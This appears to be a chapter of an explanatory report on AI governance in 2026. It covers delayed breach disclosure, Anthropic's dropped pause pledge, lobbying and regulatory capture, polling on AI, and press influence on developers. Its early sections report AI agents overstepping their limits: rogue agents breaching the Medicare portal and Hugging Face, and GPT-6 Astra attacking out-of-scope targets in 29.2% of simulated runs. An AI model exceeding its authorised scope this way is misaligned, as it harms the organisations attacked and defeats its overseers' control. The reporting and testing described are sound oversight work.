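Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's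 office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

OpenAI did not notice the breach for about eight weeks, then knew about it for another four without telling the agency. The government was responsible for the final nine days of delay. Those days matter less than the four weeks, but they show that ministries, like companies, can delay a warning. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

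Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. That would explain a delay of a few days better than one of four weeks, particularly as he also described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". But OpenAI was going through an enormous amount of material, and by the hearing it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Kwon agreed the breach might never have been discovered without the email.

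US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had less success when they wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer, according to Fortune.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Unlike those two failures to notice or report something, Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 was deliberate. Since 2023, Anthropic had promised in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The version that took effect on 24 February removed that promise. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

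Anthropic reasoned that if one company paused, the others would continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and a careful company that had fallen behind would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is the two-firm example from one firm's point of view, and the logic is sound if rivals would in fact continue. But every developer can use the same argument about every other developer. The argument also removes the promise when people most needed it, because the temptation to continue is strongest when rivals are close, whereas a company with a long lead could stop without much risk of losing it.

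Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes roadmaps for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders can learn more about what the company is doing, but they can no longer hold it to a specific promise.

### When developers did stop

Anthropic still paused some of its work after dropping the pledge. In August 2026 it halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and in November it delayed the early training of its next model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped part of its training and locked away the model chiefly responsible. It said at the end of August that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that the work on safeguards had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

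In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best evidence that self-restraint can work. Outsiders could not have run those tests without access to the model, and the company had a commercial reason to ignore the problem.

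The decision to shelve the release is only partly reassuring. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for customers. The decision also came after two months of hearings, subpoenas and bad headlines, which must have raised what OpenAI expected another accident to cost (the $20 billion in the earlier example). A company that becomes more careful for that reason is still being careful, but partly because of pressure from outsiders.

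### Officials as testers

Governments can depend less on companies by running their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models before and after release. In September 2026 it published results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just begun to release. In a simulation, an early version of Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

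OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off for the test, so customers would not have seen the same behavior. But the test showed that the newer model was more than four times as likely to exceed its instructions, a result that a company would be unlikely to include in its marketing. The institute's weakness is that it needs developers' agreement for access and has no power to stop a release. It published these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI had started supplying Astra to selected customers. The institute may well have told OpenAI earlier, but the public got the results too late to object before those customers had the model.

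In June 2026 the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

### Regulatory capture

Officials who have the power to stop a company may still come to share its views. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as requiring both a policy that harms the public interest and industry influence that brought the policy about. Under this definition, a foolish law that no company lobbied for is not capture, and neither is following a company's good advice.

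Wei and his colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy in 17 sessions during January and February 2024. The group included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, with a few from Britain and the European Union. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

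Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about as well as which answers they choose, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company might argue that regulation would let China win, or publish its own safety policy, which then becomes the starting point for the law. One former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

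Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews. It includes private meetings and dinners, and one interviewee said elected officials feel that refusing to see lobbyists would be a snub. Ten interviews covered influence over academics, who often need a company's money or computing power to study large models. In nine, experts described companies managing information, for instance by saying little about their training data. The news media and status each came up in seven. Status matters because some politicians like to be close to a famous chief executive and may defer to anyone who builds the technology.

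Most of those interviewed did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. Most feared weak rules or none at all, whereas in the classic economic theory large companies use strict rules to shut out small competitors. Only three discussed attempts to use policy against competitors. The study reports what informed people believed and can't measure how much any channel changed a law. Showing people a list of mechanisms also makes them more likely to mention those mechanisms. The interviews took place before the lobbying of the last two years.

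A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), drew up 27 patterns of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. It found 249 cases. The most common included claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. This fits what Wei's experts said about agenda-setting, but the results depend on what reporters choose to quote, and a claim that a rule would stifle innovation may be right.

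Public alarm doesn't automatically protect against capture either. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to calm the public may make capture more likely. They know they don't understand the technology, so they turn for help to the large companies that do, which have their own interests in what the law says. Waiting doesn't remove this danger, because the companies will still know more than the lawmakers next year. Governments need their own technical staff, which is also one of the remedies Wei and his colleagues recommend.

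### Lobbyists and former officials

The number of people paid to lobby the US government on AI has risen quickly. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hirings, and unions, universities and campaign groups made up the rest. The count comes from Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for regulation, and it is broad. It includes lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and anyone who reported working on AI even once. But Public Citizen used the same method for 2022, so the broad definition does not explain the growth.

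Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Frontier developers account for a small but growing share of this. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In their filings for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million.

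Those three filings add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog Project On Government Oversight announced a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains that the totals differ because Nvidia reports its spending under a tax-code definition, while the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. It also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who said that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. That is too sweeping, because Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards among other subjects, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) noted, and the company had drafted its own federal bill, though critics thought it too weak. A filing shows what a company paid and which subjects it raised, as Exame's *OpenAI,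 Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, but not which side the company took on each clause or whether anyone in government changed their mind.

People move between government and companies too. The Revolving Door Project, another watchdog, has identified 98 senior Biden administration officials who went on to companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. It acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have forced out some who wanted to stay in government. The number is also hard to interpret without knowing how many senior officials left, or how many of them had anything to do with AI.

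Two appointments show that AI companies are looking for government experience and contacts, which a small campaign group would find hard to match. In January 2026 OpenAI hired Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to the governor of California, one of the states with a frontier AI law, to run its global policy work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). A month later Anthropic gave a board seat to Chris Liddell, deputy chief of staff in the White House during President Trump's first term, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). Both had left those government jobs years earlier, so neither appointment looks like a reward for a recent favour.

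Former officials also join the critics. Amba Kak advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI under President Biden and now helps to run the AI Now Institute, which told the *Financial Times* that the industry was lobbying to deter regulation. It is more worrying that officials might go easy on a company because they hope to work there later. Lists of appointments can't reveal that. One of Wei's interviewees expected the problem to grow once there were detailed rules to interpret, because the people who had written them would be very valuable to the industry.

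### What outsiders could have caught

Nobody outside OpenAI could have acted on the warnings of May and June or the GPT-6.1 Astra test results, because nobody outside knew about them. An independent auditor with access to the alerts might have asked why the hacking test was still running, but might also have made the same mistake as OpenAI's own staff, who looked into the alert of 27 June and let the test continue. An employee who could take the problem above their manager, or to a regulator, without risking their job would have been a better protection.

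Outsiders were well placed to catch the break-in at Hugging Face, and Hugging Face caught it by monitoring its own systems. Services Australia had the same opportunity with the Medicare portal but missed it for almost three months. Anyone could find other failures without inside knowledge, by comparing the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy or by reading a lobbying return. The government's nine-day delay became public because an Australian senator, Fatima Payman, requested the documents and a minister released them in November.

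The two kinds of discovery can also depend on each other. Only OpenAI could find the Medicare breach in its records, but it did so during a review of past incidents that followed the revelations about Hugging Face. Hugging Face's announcement may not have caused the review, since OpenAI's own alert went off on 19 July and might have led to the same search. Still, the timing suggests that a company looks harder at its records once one of its failures is public.

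A legal deadline would solve part of the problem. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. If Australia had applied a 15-day limit to the Medicare breach, counting from OpenAI's internal record of 12 August, the company would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. The limit would not have shortened the eight weeks before 12 August, when OpenAI did not know about the breach.

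## What do people want done about AI, and how much do they care?

Legislators decide whether to set a legal deadline for reporting AI incidents, and voters' opinions have some influence on them. American polls from the autumn of 2026 leave little doubt that most Americans want AI developed more slowly and under stricter rules. The polls provide much less information about which rules people would choose, or what they would give up to get them.

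### A majority for slowing down

The best-documented poll comes from AP-NORC (2026), a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans, according to the centre's summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

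Other pollsters asked different questions and got similar answers. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that 55% thought slowing AI down would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave people four options. Of those polled, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

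Many people don't trust AI companies or the government to deal with AI's risks. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough or at all. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 54% said the same of Congress.

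### How far out could the 64% be?

Any sample can differ from the whole population by chance. If a share *p* of a simple random sample of *n* people gives some answer, the margin of error at the 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is 0.64 and *n* is 2,140, the margin is 2.0 percentage points.

AP-NORC's published margin is larger, at 2.9 points. Some groups are harder to reach than others, so pollsters give some answers more weight to make the sample match the population, which makes the sample about as precise as a smaller one. The published margin also normally describes a result near 50%, for which the simple formula gives 2.1 points. Increasing the 2.0 by the ratio of 2.9 to 2.1 gives about 2.8, so the true figure probably lies between 61% and 67%. The 22-point gap between the parties is also much larger than its margin of error. AP-NORC's margins are 4.3 points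 for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so the margin on the difference is about 6.4 points (the square root of 4.3² + 4.7²).

Small changes between polls call for more caution. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points, so the rise to a record may be due to chance.

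### The same fear in three wordings

The margin of error covers only chance differences in who is sampled. The wording of a question can change a result much more, as three polls on whether AI might end humanity show. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the lowest figure, from a poll with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos published in October.

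| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned (38% very) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% of registered voters agreed |
| ABC News/Post/Ipsos | How high the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% said high |

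The gap between the top and bottom rows is 40 points, about 14 times the sampling error on AP-NORC's 64%. The answers are compatible, because someone can believe that AI could destroy humanity, be somewhat concerned about it, and still not think the risk is high. But a campaigner who quotes the 73% and a sceptic who quotes the 33% will give readers very different impressions of public opinion, even though both figures come from real polls.

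Poll results also depend on which answers people are offered. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, which leaves 3% for anything else. AP-NORC let people say "neither", and 39% did, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. This suggests that many of the voters in the Fox News poll had no real preference, despite the narrow Democratic lead.

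Some poll questions also include an argument for one of the answers. TechNet (2025), a technology industry group, reported that 68% of voters agreed that state and local authorities "may not have the knowledge and capacity" to identify security weaknesses and should not set AI security standards. Agreeing with the first half of that statement put some pressure on voters to agree with the second. A month later, Fox News asked voters a more neutral question about who should oversee AI, and 26% chose state governments while 24% chose Congress.

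### Opinions on an unfamiliar subject

Some people will give opinions on things they know nothing about. In a study published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati-area residents about the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. They may have guessed what the act was from its official-sounding name and answered sincerely on that basis.

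In June 2026, 48% of the 1,033 registered voters surveyed by the communications firm Narrative Strategies (2026) said they had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI. But people can hear a lot about AI without learning what an independent audit of a frontier model involves, and they can still answer a yes-or-no question about audits.

One precaution in polling is to offer people a neutral option. In February and March 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults about building data centres in their area. Its *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 49% opposed it, 21% supported it and 30% chose "neither". In NBC's exit poll at the November midterms, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Opposition probably grew over those months, and voters differ from adults as a whole. But if the exit poll offered no neutral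 option, some of the increase could come from people who would have chosen "neither" in the earlier survey.

Another precaution is to explain the subject first. For a survey released in August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave respondents a short briefing on what AI programs do and where companies and governments use them. Respondents also considered the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Many found it persuasive, yet majorities of both parties still backed five proposals for regulation then before Congress, according to CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This is better evidence of support than answers to a bare question, because respondents had considered an objection first. The results still depend on who writes the briefing, and reading a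 few paragraphs alone is much less thorough than the days of evidence and discussion that a mini-public offers.

### Why 3% and 56% can both be right

Most people have opinions on many subjects that never affect how they vote. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. Pollsters measure it in different ways, and in 2026 their results looked very inconsistent.

In an October NBC News poll, only 3% chose AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In NBC's exit poll a few weeks later, 56% of midterm voters called data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

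The October question allowed one answer, while voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues a major factor, which is why corruption and the cost of living could each be named by roughly nine in ten, according to CBS News (2026). When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial one. That may not be independent confirmation, since American networks have usually shared their exit-poll data. The 56% is therefore good evidence that data centres were on most voters' minds, but not that they changed many votes.

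Change over time is more informative, as long as the question stays the same. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance but found that it had risen more in a year than any other. According to a second-hand report, the share of people naming AI as a priority rose from 7% to 21% in polls by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Navigator's figures are comparable with NBC's 3% only if it also limited people to one choice. Blue Rose and Navigator both want Democrats to find winning issues, so they have a reason to notice a rising one, but also to measure it accurately.

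Beliefs about the danger have changed much less. In October, 62% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control, roughly the same share as in August 2025, even though AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers in between. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had also hardly moved since March. The number of people who treat an existing worry as a political issue seems to have grown. That change matters more to politicians, because they can easily ignore an opinion that never affects a vote.

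People also worry less about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on others. In Reuters/Ipsos's October poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. In an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll, in June, 53% feared that AI could put them or someone they lived with out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The June poll was unusually large, with 4,531 interviews and a margin of error of 1.5 points (Ipsos, 2026). In Annenberg's survey, only 28% were very or somewhat worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI, although another 30% were not working. These polls covered different groups in different months, so the exact drops mean little. But ABC News found the same pattern within a single poll, in which 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. People vote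 on how they think the country is doing as well as on their own finances, but a threat to someone else's job may not get many of them to attend a public meeting.

### What does a vote against a data centre mean?

An exit-poll question about data centres, or about AI and data centres together, misclassifies some voters. It counts someone who opposes a data centre because of the noise or the electricity bill as worried about AI, even if they have no view on whether a frontier model might help a terrorist. It may also miss someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction but doesn't object to a data centre outside town.

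Interest groups can read their own causes into public opposition to data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin quote Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who said data centres stand for people's fear "about being replaced by AI" as well as for rising energy prices. In the same article, Lori Lodes, president of the environmental group Climate Power, said the issue "really defined affordability". Reason, a libertarian magazine, also linked the anger to electricity prices and concluded that 2026 was a data centre election. That conclusion is more credible because the magazine supports data centres, but it is about data centres, not AI in general. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls them "a convenient proxy" for wider debates, including the one about the wealth and influence of technology billionaires.

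The two kinds of concern overlap. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. But voters could have taken "harm" to mean lost jobs, cheating at school or a pandemic.

Polls distinguish people's concerns better when they ask about particular dangers. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. These answers suggest substantial public concern about the dangers frontier developers test for, especially hacking, but they don't show how many people would vote on that concern. To find out, a pollster would have to ask voters how much a candidate's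 position on, say, testing powerful models before release matters to them, and ask about data centres separately.

### Experts and the public

In 2024 the Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, most of them found through AI conference programmes. The results, published in April 2025, showed that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups hardly differed on regulation, with 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worrying more that the government would not go far enough than that it would go too far.

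Experts' greater knowledge probably explains some of the first gap, but experts also have careers in AI and tend to be paid well for them. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect. These men and women all know a great deal about AI, so something besides knowledge must be involved.

Experts are not always calmer than the public. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The share depended on how the question was worded, so wording affects experts' answers too. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. A member of the public who sees a "high risk" of extinction may have a similar number in mind. Sunstein's worry that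 the public exaggerates frightening dangers is hard to apply when specialists disagree this much about how large the danger is.

### Outside the United States

Britons want regulation too. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, and 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. In the European Union, a Eurobarometer survey of more than 26,000 people in spring 2024 found that 62% viewed robots and AI at work positively and 84% thought these technologies needed careful management, which means many people held both views.

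People in parts of Asia are far more optimistic about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban and better educated than the country's population, and some people there may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. But South Korea is a democracy with open debate about AI, and in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, compared with 50% of Americans. American opinion is therefore a poor guide to what people elsewhere want, even though most frontier developers are American. These surveys predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed opinions in South Korea as well as the United States.

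### Which rules, and at what price?

Voters who agree that AI should be developed carefully may still disagree about much else, including who should oversee it. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Asked who should oversee it, 28% chose the technology industry, and no other option drew more support. A legislator could learn from this poll that voters want caution, but not whether they want a federal agency, the states or the companies to be responsible for it.

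Support for a goal is also weak evidence of what people would sacrifice for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* seems to conflict with the majorities for slowing down, but someone who wants both a lead and a slower pace isn't necessarily confused. They may hope that China will slow down too. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose in September, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

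Quinnipiac came closer to asking about a tradeoff. In its poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% were opposed. But most people already wanted AI to slow down, so they would hardly have seen this as a drawback. A harder test would be to ask whether they would accept a useful medical tool arriving two years late, or pay $10 a month more for software. Even those answers would need to be discounted, because economists have often found that people say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do.

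## Can the press change what AI developers do?

Few of the people who told pollsters that AI was developing too fast had ever seen a frontier developer's test results. If a company keeps quiet about what happened inside it, they usually have to learn about it from reporters. Three AI companies have changed a rule or admitted a failure after reporters started asking questions, and the records are good enough to judge roughly how much the reporters contributed.

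### From a document to a decision

An investigation often starts with a person who has something the company hasn't published, such as a contract, a rulebook or the log of a failed test. The reporter checks that it is genuine and asks the company to comment. The company then learns what will be in the story, sometimes weeks before the public does, and can deny the facts, explain them or fix the problem. After publication, the story's effect depends on readers who can put pressure on the company. Customers may leave, staff may ask awkward questions at the next company meeting, investors may worry about lawsuits, and legislators may write letters or call hearings. Executives then weigh changing course against waiting for people to lose interest.

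Much of the press's influence on AI developers depends on agenda-setting, the effect of news coverage on which problems the public and decision-makers attend to. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in a 1972 study, for which they had asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most in the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' ranking of the issues almost exactly matched the amount of news coverage each had received, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation doesn't show whether the coverage or the concern came first, because editors may have been covering what voters already cared about.

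In a later experiment, Gary King and colleagues (2017) dealt with this problem by recruiting 48 mostly small American news outlets and choosing at random when groups of them would publish stories on a given subject. Over a week, the stories produced extra Twitter posts equal to about 63% of a normal day's discussion of that subject. This suggests that even small outlets can get people talking. It is harder to test whether companies act on such discussion.

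### Bad press and 252 policy changes

The best quantitative evidence is about social media companies, not AI developers. In a 2024 paper in *Political Communication*, Nahema Marchal and colleagues examined whether Facebook, Twitter and YouTube were more likely to change their user policies after bad press. They collected articles that 26 American and British outlets published between January 2005 and January 2021, and kept 19,560 that were about one of the companies and named it in the headline. They also identified 252 substantial changes since 2007 in an archive of terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines. Facebook made 126, Twitter 90 and YouTube 36.

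The researchers trained software to sort the articles. One program removed those that only mentioned a platform in passing, such as a report that a politician had joined Twitter. It was right 95% of the time on new articles. Another used the headline and opening sentences to classify whether an article criticised the company. This was harder, and the program was right 80% of the time. It classed 34% of the articles as negative, most of them about Facebook. Random classification mistakes usually make a real effect look smaller, but mistakes that follow a pattern could distort the result in either direction.

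The researchers used a recurrent-event survival model to connect the coverage with the changes. Medical researchers use survival models to estimate how a factor such as smoking alters a person's risk of dying in a given week, provided the person has lived that long. Here the event was a policy change, and each change restarted the clock. The factor was all the negative coverage since the company's last change, counted with a week's delay to give the company time to react. The model produces a hazard ratio, which is how much each extra unit of coverage multiplies the chance of a change at that moment.

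| Factor | Hazard ratio | Chance of a policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Negative coverage | 1.06 | 6% higher per unit |
| Negative coverage of the company's policies and strategy | 1.05 | 5% higher per unit |
| Coverage that was not negative | 0.97 | 3% lower per unit |
| Total coverage | 0.98 | 2% lower per unit |
| Coverage of regulators acting against the company | 0.87 | 13% lower per unit |
| A competitor had recently changed its own policies | 0.68 | 32% lower |

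The ratios multiply, so ten extra units of negative coverage would raise the chance of a change by 79% (1.06 to the power of 10). But a critical article also adds to total coverage, so if the model measured both in the same units, one more would raise the chance by about 4% (1.06 × 0.98), not 6%. The link was strongest in the first three months after a policy change and disappeared after about 32 weeks.

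The researchers expected the effect to depend on a company's profits, but found no sign that it did. Criticism of a company's policies had no more effect than other criticism. Oddly, news of regulatory action was associated with fewer policy changes. Perhaps lawyers tell companies not to change their terms of service during an investigation, but the study can't show this.

Marchal and her colleagues also checked whether policy changes were causing the bad press, and found no evidence of this in the four weeks after a change. They still warn that their results can't establish cause. A more serious limitation for safety is that they counted the policy changes without examining their content. A new policy might have addressed the critics' concerns, left them unaddressed or made things worse.

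Their figures also show that a single case can mislead. Facebook changed a policy about once every six weeks on average. If those changes came at random, the chance of one within four weeks after any given news story would be about even. So when a company is always revising its rules, as frontier developers are, a change soon after a story is weak evidence that the story caused it.

Some of this should carry over to AI. Google owns YouTube and Meta owns Facebook, so two of the companies in the study now train frontier models. All frontier developers also need public goodwill and have to recruit people who read the news. But the platforms depended on advertisers, who don't want their ads to appear beside a scandal. Much of an AI developer's income comes instead from subscribers and businesses that mainly want a model that works.

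The decisions differ even more. A company can rewrite its terms of service in an afternoon, but holding back a model may cost it months of revenue, and outsiders may never learn that it considered doing so. The study gives reason to expect that steady criticism will change what AI developers publish, but much less reason to expect that it will change which models they train.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

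On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper wrote, in a passage reposted by the blogger Willison, that this equity was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign anyway, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

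Altman replied in a post, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Within about a week, the company promised not to take back vested equity and began writing to former employees to release them from the ban on criticism.

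The timing is consistent with press influence, since the clause had been in place since 2019 and OpenAI dropped it within days of Vox's story. But in a leaked message quoted by another blogger, Hasnain, Jason Kwon told staff that the company's team had caught the problem about a month earlier. If that is true, OpenAI knew about the problem before Vox did. It had not yet released the people who had signed, however. Vox also obtained company documents with Altman's signature, and Gizmodo reported that these suggested he had known about the terms after all.

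Another plausible explanation is that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, both resigned that same week, which gave the company good reason to calm its staff whatever Vox wrote. I would normally read such a record cautiously, but this sequence of events is hard to explain without the Vox story. OpenAI might well have dropped the clause from new contracts eventually, but Vox's reporting probably made it act within days and include people who had already left.

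It took longer to find out whether the change was real. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out how few former employees had publicly confirmed their release. Their silence was hard to interpret, because they might have had nothing to say or might still have been bound by an agreement they couldn't disclose. Better evidence came in April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees had asked a federal judge to let them weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Their brief accused the company of betraying its mission, which would have been reckless if OpenAI could still cancel their equity.

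### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters obtained a Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Among other things, they could hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters sent Meta questions early in the month, and Meta deleted the passages that allowed this. Reuters published its story on 14 August, and Global News carried it as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta changed its rules before the public had heard of them, so the near certainty of a scandal was enough to make it act.

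The evidence is unusually good, because Meta itself confirmed that it had removed the passages after Reuters contacted it. Its spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. According to the document, though, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

A lawsuit is a poor explanation for the deletion. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, not Meta, and did so after the Reuters story came out. Their case explains some of what followed much better. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes the new rules both companies soon introduced for teenagers' use of chatbots. By then, the companies faced bad press, angry politicians and the threat of damages all at once.

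Before the Reuters story, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, and Senator Edward Markey had written to Mark Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023. The passages were still in Meta's document in August 2025. After the story, Markey's office sent Meta another letter, arguing that the late deletion proved the company had no regard for child safety. The document itself probably made the difference, because a company can dismiss one ugly conversation as a malfunction more easily than a written permission its own lawyers approved.

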